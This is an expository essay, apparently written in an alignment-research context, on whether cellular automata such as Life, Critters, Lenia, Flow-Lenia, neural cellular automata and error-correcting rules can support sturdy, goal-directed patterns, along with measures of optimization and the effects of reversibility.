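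Flint's *The ground of optimization* describes optimizing systems as systems that move from a large basin of states into a small target, and it applies this account to physically closed systems. The same counting limits the account. If the physics is reversible, N starting states must lead to N different states, so a target that holds all the results must have at least as many members as the basin. The definition still works for builders and houses, but only because "there is a house here" restricts just the features people care about and leaves the air, the ground and the builders' waste heat in any of an enormous number of states.

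### A soup that scores 8,000 bits

On Yudkowsky's measure, a state scores more bits the fewer states rank at least as high. Suppose we rank the states of a 100-by-100 board by emptiness, with fewer on cells counting as better. A half-full soup has a typical rank and scores about one bit. Beer's boards of this size settled at a density of about 0.029, or 290 on cells. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible boards, about 2¹⁸⁸⁸ have 290 on cells or fewer, so the settled board scores

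10,000 − 1,888 ≈ 8,100 bits.

Nothing on the board was trying to empty it.

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) gives a related measure. One writes down a probability model of the desired world and the most efficient code for that model, which gives likely states short descriptions. Optimizing then means changing the world so that it takes fewer bits to describe in this code. The average length splits into two parts:

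average description length = entropy of the world + divergence of the world from the model.

Under a model in which each cell is on independently with probability 0.029, an on cell takes 5.11 bits to describe and an off cell takes 0.04. A half-full soup then takes about 25,750 bits, of which 10,000 are entropy and 15,750 are divergence. The settled board takes about 1,890 bits. In a reversible automaton the entropy would stay at 10,000 bits, and only the divergence could fall. If the soup starts with fair coin tosses, the divergence can't fall either, because a reversible rule only permutes the possible boards, which leaves them all equally likely.

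Wentworth's bits don't measure optimization on an absolute scale. MacDermott shows that a gain in bits equals the gain in expected utility that defines the model, so doubling the utility function also doubles the measured optimization.

Yudkowsky argues that it is worth calling something an optimizer when we can't predict its steps but can predict a narrow outcome, and when no simpler description works as well. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we don't need to say that it "wants" to. A soup meets the first condition, since we can't follow its steps without running the rule but know it will end as ash. It fails the second, because "soups settle" lets us predict everything that "the soup is trying to become sparse" does.

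### Which baseline?

The 8,100 bits come from comparing the settled board with boards whose cells are set by coin tosses. The obvious correction is to use what Life does anyway as the baseline, by comparing the board with other settled boards of the same size. An average settled board ranks about halfway among them and scores about one bit.

This changes the score a real machine would get. Suppose a machine clears every object from a 100-by-100 patch of ash. Measured against coin tosses, the empty patch scores the maximum of 10,000 bits, but most of that comes from the soup settling into ash before the machine arrived. Measured against ash, the score depends on how often a patch is empty by chance. If the roughly 67 objects per patch were scattered independently, that probability would be e⁻⁶⁷, which gives about 97 bits. Ash is clumpier than that, so the true figure is lower.

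A baseline for a single pattern is harder to choose. To find out what an eater contributes, one would run the board with and without it, but one must decide what to put in the eater's cells in the second run. If they are off, the glider flies on. If they hold a block, the glider may hit it and produce four beehives, so the eater appears to have achieved more. A commenter on MacDermott's post argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. It is easy to get hold of a water bottle when one is within reach and extremely hard to make one out of matter at thermal equilibrium, so specifying in advance which case applies supplies most of the measure's answer. In Life one can at least run every alternative and see how the choice affects the result, although the rule doesn't determine which baseline to use.

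A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 uses a baseline of a different kind. They compare a controller that has information about a system with one that acts blindly. If ΔH is the drop in the system's entropy, then

ΔH ≤ (largest drop any blind controller could achieve) + (information the controller has about the system).

Any fixed sequence of turns permutes the states of a Rubik's Cube, so a blind solver can't reduce the entropy. To solve every scramble, a solver has to get all 65 bits from looking at the cube. In Life, entropy can fall a lot without any sensing, since a soup of 10,000 cells loses more than 8,000 bits when left alone. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a machine in Life must sense the ash to clear it, so it doesn't rule out the fixed routines that itaibn0 had in mind. Machines in our world don't always have to sense what they put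 in order either. A refrigerator cools food without measuring its molecules, but it needs power and somewhere to put the heat.

### The control question without erasure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised two objections to using Life in the discussion of Flint's control question. Our physics is reversible, so the task must be impossible on average, and a designer can succeed only by assuming something about the surroundings, such as sparsity. Our physics also conserves energy, mass and momentum, which seem fundamental to how we build and defend things. Christiano thought it would be better to study simple rules that share these features.

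The first objection is easy to make exact. Suppose that coin tosses set the whole board, the designer's corner included, and that a reversible rule runs for 10⁶⁰ steps. The rule permutes the boards, so the final board is as random as the first and shows a smiley face with some tiny probability f. The designer's chosen setting turns up in the corner by chance on one board in 2^(10⁴⁰). Even if every face came from one of those boards,

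success rate ≤ f × 2^(10⁴⁰).

Even an undemanding face, whose dark parts cover a tenth of the board and have 60% of their cells on instead of half, has a probability of only about 2^(−2.9 × 10⁵⁷) of arising from coin tosses, so the designer's 10⁴⁰ bits make a negligible difference. The face would be possible only if it were so faint that its dark parts differed from the background by about two cells in ten billion. Lowering the required success rate from 99% to 1% would save fewer than seven bits.

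A commenter called Ben described the same limit. He said a machine can use anything it finds as fuel, which becomes more random, or as canvas, which becomes less random, but usually not as both. If fair coin tosses set every cell outside the designer's corner, that region contains no fuel.

None of this applies to Life, where the bound fails at its first step because the rule can turn different boards into the same board. JenniferRM, who had also watched gliders make ash grow, expected that clearing ash would require a minimum number of bits of information about it, as with Maxwell's demon. Altair replied that entropy can fall everywhere at once in Life, and took this as a good reason to believe that an ash-clearing machine is possible. But it only removes one argument against such a machine. The merging of boards did not stop streams of gliders from turning ash into more ash.

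### Critters

When Flint asked for an automaton with both features Christiano wanted, Oscar Cunningham suggested Critters, which Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus described in 1987. Critters divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and updates each block as a unit, rather than updating each cell according to its neighbours. At the next step the division shifts by one cell diagonally, so each new block contains one cell from each of four old blocks, which lets influence spread.

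| On cells in the block | What happens | Blocks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four turn on | 1 |
| 1 | every cell flips, leaving three on | 4 |
| 2 | nothing changes | 6 |
| 3 | every cell flips, and the block turns by 180 degrees | 4 |
| 4 | all four turn off | 1 |

The 16 possible blocks lead to 16 different blocks, so the whole automaton is reversible. Empty space flashes on and off under this rule. Swapping on and off at every second step keeps the background off and makes the automaton easier to follow. A lone on cell jumps to the opposite corner of a block and back, in a cycle of four steps.

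With this swap, the number of on cells never changes. In the table, a block with k on cells always becomes one with 4 − k, and the swap turns that back into k. Critters also preserves whether the number of on cells along every second diagonal is odd or even.

Critters has gliders and oscillators, and collisions between gliders can carry out logic, so it supports universal computers. Christiano asked why people talk about Life so much more than Critters. Cunningham's reasons were that Life's rule is simpler and that self-replication is harder to demonstrate in Critters, where a replicator "would have to be fed". A machine with a million on cells can't become two such machines unless it collects another million from its surroundings. Similarly, no finite glider gun can fire forever, because each glider carries away some of the gun's cells.

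Conservation also weakens Christiano's example of a helpful assumption, a sparse board. Under a reversible rule that could create on cells, a sparse board would leave plenty of room for order. In Critters, a board with one cell in a billion on at random is already as disordered as a board with that many on cells can be, and it stays that way. The bound on the designer's success still applies with slightly different numbers, and the designer still can't produce the face. A board with crowded regions beside empty ones would help, much as an engine needs something hot and something cold.

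*Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* makes the broader case for a change of setting. It lists six pieces of alignment work from 2019 to 2022 that used Life, Flint's essay and Krakovna and Kumar's definitions among them. Researchers needn't give up Life's rule entirely to follow this advice. Christiano mentioned second-order automata, in which the next state depends on the last two. If F is Life's rule and cells are 0 or 1, one can set

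x(t + 1) = F(x(t)) + x(t − 1), keeping only whether the sum is odd or even.

Adding F(x(t)) again recovers x(t − 1), so this automaton is reversible for any F. But it is no longer Life, and there is no reason to expect Life's gliders and eaters to exist in it.

### Changing any region from outside

Reversibility rules out some kinds of control but makes another kind possible. In 2010 Dominik Janzing called an automaton physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, one can set up the cells outside so that the ordinary rule carries out the transformation. In such an automaton, for example, some arrangement of the outside cells would swap on and off throughout a square of a million cells, whatever the square contained. Janzing was interested in worlds where the line between a controlled system and its controller can be moved, so that the controller can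 itself be controlled. He asked whether any automaton is physically universal.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained on his blog in 2014 why computational universality isn't enough. In Life, a lone live cell in the middle of the square would vanish before any machinery outside could detect it, so the machinery couldn't treat that square differently from an empty one. Life also fails because no machinery can produce orphans. A reversible automaton can also fail if its rule allows impenetrable walls, because nothing outside a sealed box could detect what was inside.

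Luke Schaeffer, then Aaronson's student at MIT, answered Janzing's question by constructing a physically universal automaton. Like Critters, it has two states per cell and works on two-by-two blocks. Cells that are on behave like particles, and if the space around a region is empty, every particle in the region eventually leaves. Machinery placed further away can catch the particles, use them to reconstruct what the region contained, compute the desired result and send back particles that assemble it. Salo and Törmä later found a one-dimensional physically universal automaton.

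The drawback of this openness is that nothing can be sealed off from its surroundings. A physically universal automaton can't contain anything like the kynnös ring, and in Schaeffer's automaton a machine alone in empty space disperses. An agent there would need surroundings that kept it together, and it could always be taken apart if they were different.

Physical universality is almost the reverse of what the control question asks for. Janzing's designer controls everything outside a finite region and can use as much of it as needed, whereas Flint's controls one small corner and must affect everything else. In a reversible world, the first kind of control doesn't help achieve the second. To turn a region of n random cells into a fixed pattern, the surroundings have to absorb n bits, so the designer must prepare at least n cells outside the region. Schaeffer's automaton allows any change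 to any region, but this requirement means that no small corner of it could draw a visible face across a board of random cells. In Life, many changes to a region are impossible, but no counting argument of this kind rules out drawing the face.

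## Do other cellular automata support sturdier agents?

In Schaeffer's automaton, any machine can be taken apart from outside. Other researchers have changed the rule for the opposite reason, to get patterns that hold together when hit. Some softened Life's rule so that no single cell matters much, and some trained rules that regrow a damaged shape. Others proved that certain rules keep working despite random errors all over the board.

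### Lenia

Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, generalized Life so that space, time and the state of a cell are all nearly continuous. A cell can hold any value from 0 to 1. Each step has three parts:

1. Take a weighted average, u, of the cells within a fixed radius. The weights are called the kernel. In the simplest case they form a ring, so cells about halfway out count most.
2. Convert u into growth with a single-peaked function, usually G(u) = 2e^(−(u − μ)²/2σ²) − 1. Growth is 1 when u equals μ and falls towards −1 on either side, faster if σ is small.
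3. Add a small fraction of the growth, Δt × G(u), to the cell's value, and cut the result off at 0 and 1.

Life is a special case. Each of the eight neighbours has a weight of 1 and the cell itself has a weight of 1/2, for a total of 8.5. The time step is 1, and growth is 1 when u lies between 0.28 and 0.42 and −1 otherwise. A cell is therefore on at the next step only if its weighted count lies between 2.38 and 3.57. An off cell with three on neighbours has a count of 3 and turns on, and an on cell with two or three has a count of 2.5 or 3.5 and stays on. In every other case the count falls outside the range.

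Orbium, Lenia's best-known glider, uses μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.015, according to *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* (2024). Its cells grow only where u is within about 0.018 of 0.15, which is a narrow band. But if the kernel has a radius of 13 cells, it covers about 530 cells, and switching one fully on changes u by at most about 0.005. With a time step of 0.1, no cell can change by more than a tenth of its range in one step. Unlike in Life, a small disturbance therefore causes a small change, and the rest of the glider has several steps to respond. *Existence of Life in Lenia* (2022) explicitly assumes this smoothness, requiring that growth change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in u.

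Smoothness explains why a small disturbance does little immediate harm, but not why the creature regains its shape. Chan speculates that a feedback loop restores it. Lumps of matter produce overlapping kernel rings, the rings create peaks in u, and the peaks determine where matter can persist. If one lump is slightly out of place, the others may restore the pattern. In one test, Chan shrank an Orbium from a kernel radius of 185 cells to 15 and then enlarged it again. The enlarged Orbium was blocky at first but recovered its smooth form.

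Chan catalogued more than 400 species of these creatures, but they can be destroyed. When two Orbium collide, they may deflect each other or fuse, but one or both may also disappear, or the debris may grow without limit. No one can be certain that even an Orbium left alone will last forever, because unlike Life's glider, it never repeats exactly.

Smaller time steps don't always make a pattern more stable. Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, studied a glider in a variant where each cell moves towards a target value, which removes the need to cut values off at 0 and 1. The glider lasted for all 100 updates of the test with a time step of 0.2, but vanished early with a larger step of 0.26 and with a smaller one of 0.17. The boundary between step sizes that preserve the glider and ones that destroy it looks fractal. Chan had found that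 Orbium, by contrast, survives under a wider range of settings as the time step shrinks. Some Lenia creatures therefore depend on the coarseness of the simulation, and smoothness alone can't explain why they persist.

### Searching for creatures that get past obstacles

People found most of the early creatures by eye. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, automated the search and made survival among obstacles part of it. Their board has two layers, one for the creature and one for fixed discs that destroy any matter touching them. The creature gets no information about a disc's position until the disc has destroyed part of its edge.

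The search repeatedly chose a goal position, usually a little further away than any creature had reached. It took the most promising earlier rule and starting pattern, ran them for 50 steps, and measured how much the result differed from a compact disc of matter at the goal. It then used gradient descent to adjust both the rule and the starting pattern to reduce that difference. Early goals were in open space, but later ones were among eight disc-shaped obstacles, placed at random on each run so that a fixed route would not work reliably.

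Hamon and colleagues tested the results in runs of 2,000 steps with 24 discs, one of them placed in the creature's path. A creature counted as surviving a run if it was still a single compact object at the end. Ten searches produced 1,600 settings of the rule and starting pattern. Of these, 486 gave moving creatures, and 261 of those survived at least 95% of their runs. Random search with the same amount of computation tried 117,000 settings and found 30 moving creatures, 20 of which met the same 95% standard. The method did much better than random search, but its results were uneven. Two of the ten searches produced 183 of the 261 robust creatures, and one produced none.

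The ten best creatures from each source then faced conditions that the search had not used. The appendix to the 2024 preprint by Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, which has the same title, gives the average share of runs they survived:

| Test | From the search | From random settings | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fixed discs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Discs moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
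| Discs moving 2 cells per step | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Discs moving 3 cells per step | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Noise in every cell, strength 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Noise in every cell, strength 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The creatures from the search survive moving discs much better than the others, and among fixed discs they travel about four to six times as fast. But the handmade creatures do best under heavy noise. The search made its creatures robust to collisions with solid objects, and this robustness carried over to faster collisions but not to every kind of damage. When Hamon and colleagues left obstacles out of the training, the search produced faster creatures that survived moving discs much less often, even when compared with creatures of the same speed.

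In another test, the researchers erased part of a creature by hand with no obstacle nearby. It rebuilt the missing part and set off in a new direction. This shows that the creatures get around obstacles because damage on one side changes their shape, and the regrowth changes their heading. Like machines in Life, these creatures have to touch an object to detect it, but they usually survive the contact, so the damage can serve as the signal.

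Cool and colleagues found that Lenia creatures made their sharpest turns when a disturbance had nearly killed them. Hamon and colleagues didn't repeat that measurement, but their results suggest that a well-chosen rule can weaken the link between turning and fragility.

Some of the creatures could also share a board with copies of themselves and usually kept their separate forms, although the search had developed each one alone. In some cases two copies stayed close together, separated briefly at an obstacle and rejoined. In others a collision produced a third creature, usually when one of the two had just hit a wall and was regrowing.

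These tests are still gentler than the ash of a random Life board, because the discs don't change or send out debris when a creature hits them.

### Can Beer's method follow them?

Hamon and colleagues wanted a measure close to the glider's cognitive domain. In Lenia, a creature and its surroundings can take far too many forms for Beer's exhaustive count of surroundings, so the team sampled disturbances instead. Their measure is also looser than Beer's, because a creature that fell apart and re-formed before the end of a run could count as a survivor.

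Beer's network is also hard to adapt to continuous space, apart from the difficulty of counting. The network has a separate process for each cell, but Beer and colleagues point out that an individual in continuous space consists of a continuum of processes and of dependencies between them. They don't yet know what should replace the network, so they cannot carry out the later steps either.

They suggest approaching Lenia through two simpler automata. Larger than Life keeps cells that are on or off but lets each cell count neighbours at a greater distance. RealLife is the limit of Larger than Life as the cells shrink to points. Its space is continuous, but every point is still on or off and time still moves in whole steps. Gaul's work on continuous automata uses this setting. In RealLife it still makes sense to say that a process turned a point on.

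Lenia also lacks that starting point, because a process there only raises or lowers a value slightly, and many such changes add up before anything appears or disappears. Beer could also list the 16 exact forms of a glider, but a Lenia creature never returns to exactly the same form, so someone must decide how much variation to allow. Davis counted a glider as intact while its total matter stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 times the starting amount, but Beer's method was meant to avoid limits chosen from outside.

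### Flow-Lenia

Many settings of Lenia's rule are useless because matter spreads over the whole board or fades away. Plantec and colleagues removed both failures with Flow-Lenia, introduced in *Flow-Lenia* (2022), where matter can move but cannot appear or vanish. The kernel and growth function work as before, but their result no longer changes a cell's value directly. It is a map of how attractive each place is, and matter flows up its slopes:

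flow = (1 − α) × (slope of attractiveness) − α × (slope of density).

The second term pushes matter away from crowded places. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 as the density approaches a chosen limit, so matter doesn't pile up indefinitely.

The program moves matter by shifting each cell's contents along the flow and dividing them among the cells they now overlap. If a cell holds 10 units and the flow carries them three tenths of a cell to the right, 7 units stay and 3 move to the next cell. The total stays the same, as *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) emphasizes.

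The second change lets the rule's parameters travel with the matter. In Lenia, every cell follows the same rule, so a creature that needs a different μ has to live on a different board. In Flow-Lenia, each cell can use the parameters of the matter it contains, and when two kinds of matter flow into one cell, the program mixes their parameters or picks one set. Several species can then share a board, and one can grow only by taking matter from somewhere else. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a longer study of the same system, adds simulations with many species and with food.

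Conservation makes this world more like ours than Life is, but the rule still isn't reversible, because when one set of parameters replaces another in a cell, no record of the old set remains.

Whether it makes individuals sturdier is less clear. A Flow-Lenia creature can't evaporate, but it can still be torn apart or absorbed, even though its matter survives. Research on Flow-Lenia has mostly focused on variety. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* uses the same kind of goal-directed search as Hamon and colleagues, but its goals describe the whole board as an ecosystem rather than the endurance of one creature.

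### Neural cellular automata

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) starts with a target picture and trains a rule to grow it. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one shows whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so cells can use them to pass signals. At each step, a small neural network calculates changes to a cell's numbers from their current values and estimates of how they vary across its neighbours, from left to right and from top to bottom. All cells use the same network, which has about 8,000 adjustable weights. Only a random half of the cells update at each step, so the pattern can't depend on all cells updating together.

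Training began with a single live cell. The program ran the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, compared the result with a picture such as a lizard, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent. The lizards looked right at the end of this period, but many then kept growing or decayed, because training had not rewarded stability. The researchers therefore kept a pool of finished patterns and started many later runs from those, which trained the rule to maintain a lizard as well as grow one.

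In the next experiment, they erased random circles from some of the patterns in the pool before running them again. Rules trained without this step could repair some damage, but unreliably, and some damage set off uncontrolled growth. Rules trained with the erasures regrew large missing parts. In Flint's terms, the training widened the basin of attraction by repeatedly starting the system from states where it had been failing.

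The cells rely on one another's signals, which creates a different weakness. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo and colleagues (2021) began with an automaton whose cells form the shape of a handwritten digit and must agree on which digit it is, using only local signals. They left its rule unchanged and trained a second rule for a small, scattered share of the cells. The altered cells made the whole pattern settle on "8" whatever its shape. Similar attacks on the lizard could make it grow without a tail.

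The training had covered the gaps that erased cells leave, but a cell that sends well-formed but misleading signals causes a different kind of disturbance. This supports Krakovna and Kumar's suspicion that robustness and retargetability conflict.

The attack resembles the control question, since a few cells determine what far more cells do. But it works because the altered cells follow a different rule from the rest of the board, whereas the designer's pattern in Life has to follow the same rule as everything around it.

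### Rules that correct their own errors

Experiments with Lenia and neural automata cover a limited number of steps and kinds of damage. There are proofs that cover all time for one kind of disturbance, in which each cell has a small, independent chance of taking the wrong state at every step. They address whether anything on the board can last under these errors.

Andrei Toom proved in 1980 that a simple rule can preserve one bit of information. Each cell takes the majority state among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. We can see why this works by drawing a right triangle around an island of on cells on a board that should be entirely off. The triangle's two shorter sides are on the west and south, and its longest side faces northeast.

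- A cell west of the triangle stays off, because it and its northern neighbour are both off.
- A cell south of the triangle stays off, because it and its eastern neighbour are both off.
- A cell on the long side turns off, because its northern and eastern neighbours both lie outside the triangle.

The long side therefore moves inward at every step until nothing is left. A square island n cells wide is gone within 2n − 1 steps. Islands of off cells on a board that should be on disappear in the same way. Toom showed that if errors are rare enough, the rule clears islands faster than new errors can build them, so on an infinite board most cells keep the original state forever.

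This argument depends on the lopsided choice of neighbours. If each cell instead followed the majority among itself and all four side neighbours, a two-by-two island would never shrink, because each of its cells would have two neighbours that are on, making three of the five cells on.

Toom's rule is even simpler than Life's, but it can't support agents, because the same step that erases errors also erases every finite pattern on an empty board, including any glider or machine.

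In *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (1988), Péter Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to protect a computer made of a single row of cells. They replaced each cell with a plane of copies. Toom's rule corrects errors within each plane, and the computer's own rule acts between planes. The result can compute reliably under constant noise, but it needs a third dimension and an enormous number of copies.

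Gács later needed only one dimension, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001). Cells form colonies, and each colony runs a program that makes it behave like one large cell. These large cells form larger colonies, and so on. Each level repairs damage too extensive for the level below to repair. The paper is more than 200 pages long, and its rule is much more complicated than Life's.

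Gács's automaton has repair built into its bottom layer and every layer above it, whereas Goucher's metacell runs on a Life board that can't repair it.

These automata protect against errors in the physics, but not against collisions. One of them could simulate Life almost perfectly for any length of time, and the simulated gliders would still destroy each other when they collided, as Life's rule requires. An agent on such a board could rely on its parts, but would still have to defend itself from whatever else was there. The two computing constructions also need far more order at the start than a random board provides.

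### Designing the rule or the pattern

When a commenter on the control question brought up *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Flint replied that its training optimizes the automaton's rule, not a construction within the automaton. A lizard grows from a single live cell, but the information needed to grow it is in the network that every cell shares. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked how large the rule was compared with the picture. A lizard picture 40 cells wide and 40 high, with four numbers per cell, takes 6,400 numbers, so a rule with about 8,000 weights is larger than the picture it produces.

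In Lenia, both the rule and the starting pattern matter. In their search, Hamon and colleagues adjusted 130 of the rule's 132 parameters and a starting square of 1,600 values. The rule seems to matter more, even though the square has more values. The same creature often formed when they scrambled the square with noise or replaced it with a plain disc that was denser on one side. Smaller or perfectly even discs often died.

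In Life, by contrast, the rule contains no plan for any particular pattern, so the whole design of a gun or a constructor has to be in its starting cells. This makes Life's machines impressive as embedded agents, but it also means the rule has no built-in way to repair them when something breaks.

The sturdiness of these other automata therefore has drawbacks. Orbium-like creatures withstand disturbances that would destroy a glider, but somebody first had to find rules that suit them. They also do much less than Life's machines. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020) reports creatures that copy themselves and others that emit smaller patterns, in extended versions of the rule, but a universal constructor needs collisions with exactly repeatable results. Chan expected Lenia's imprecise collisions to make even a computer difficult to build. Gács's automaton can compute anything and keeps correcting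 itself, but only because repair is built into its rule.

A closer match to the control question would be to fix one Lenia rule and search only for starting patterns that reach different targets among random surroundings. Gradient descent could help because a slight change to a Lenia cell usually has a slight effect at first, whereas a cell in Life can't be changed slightly, since it is either on or off.
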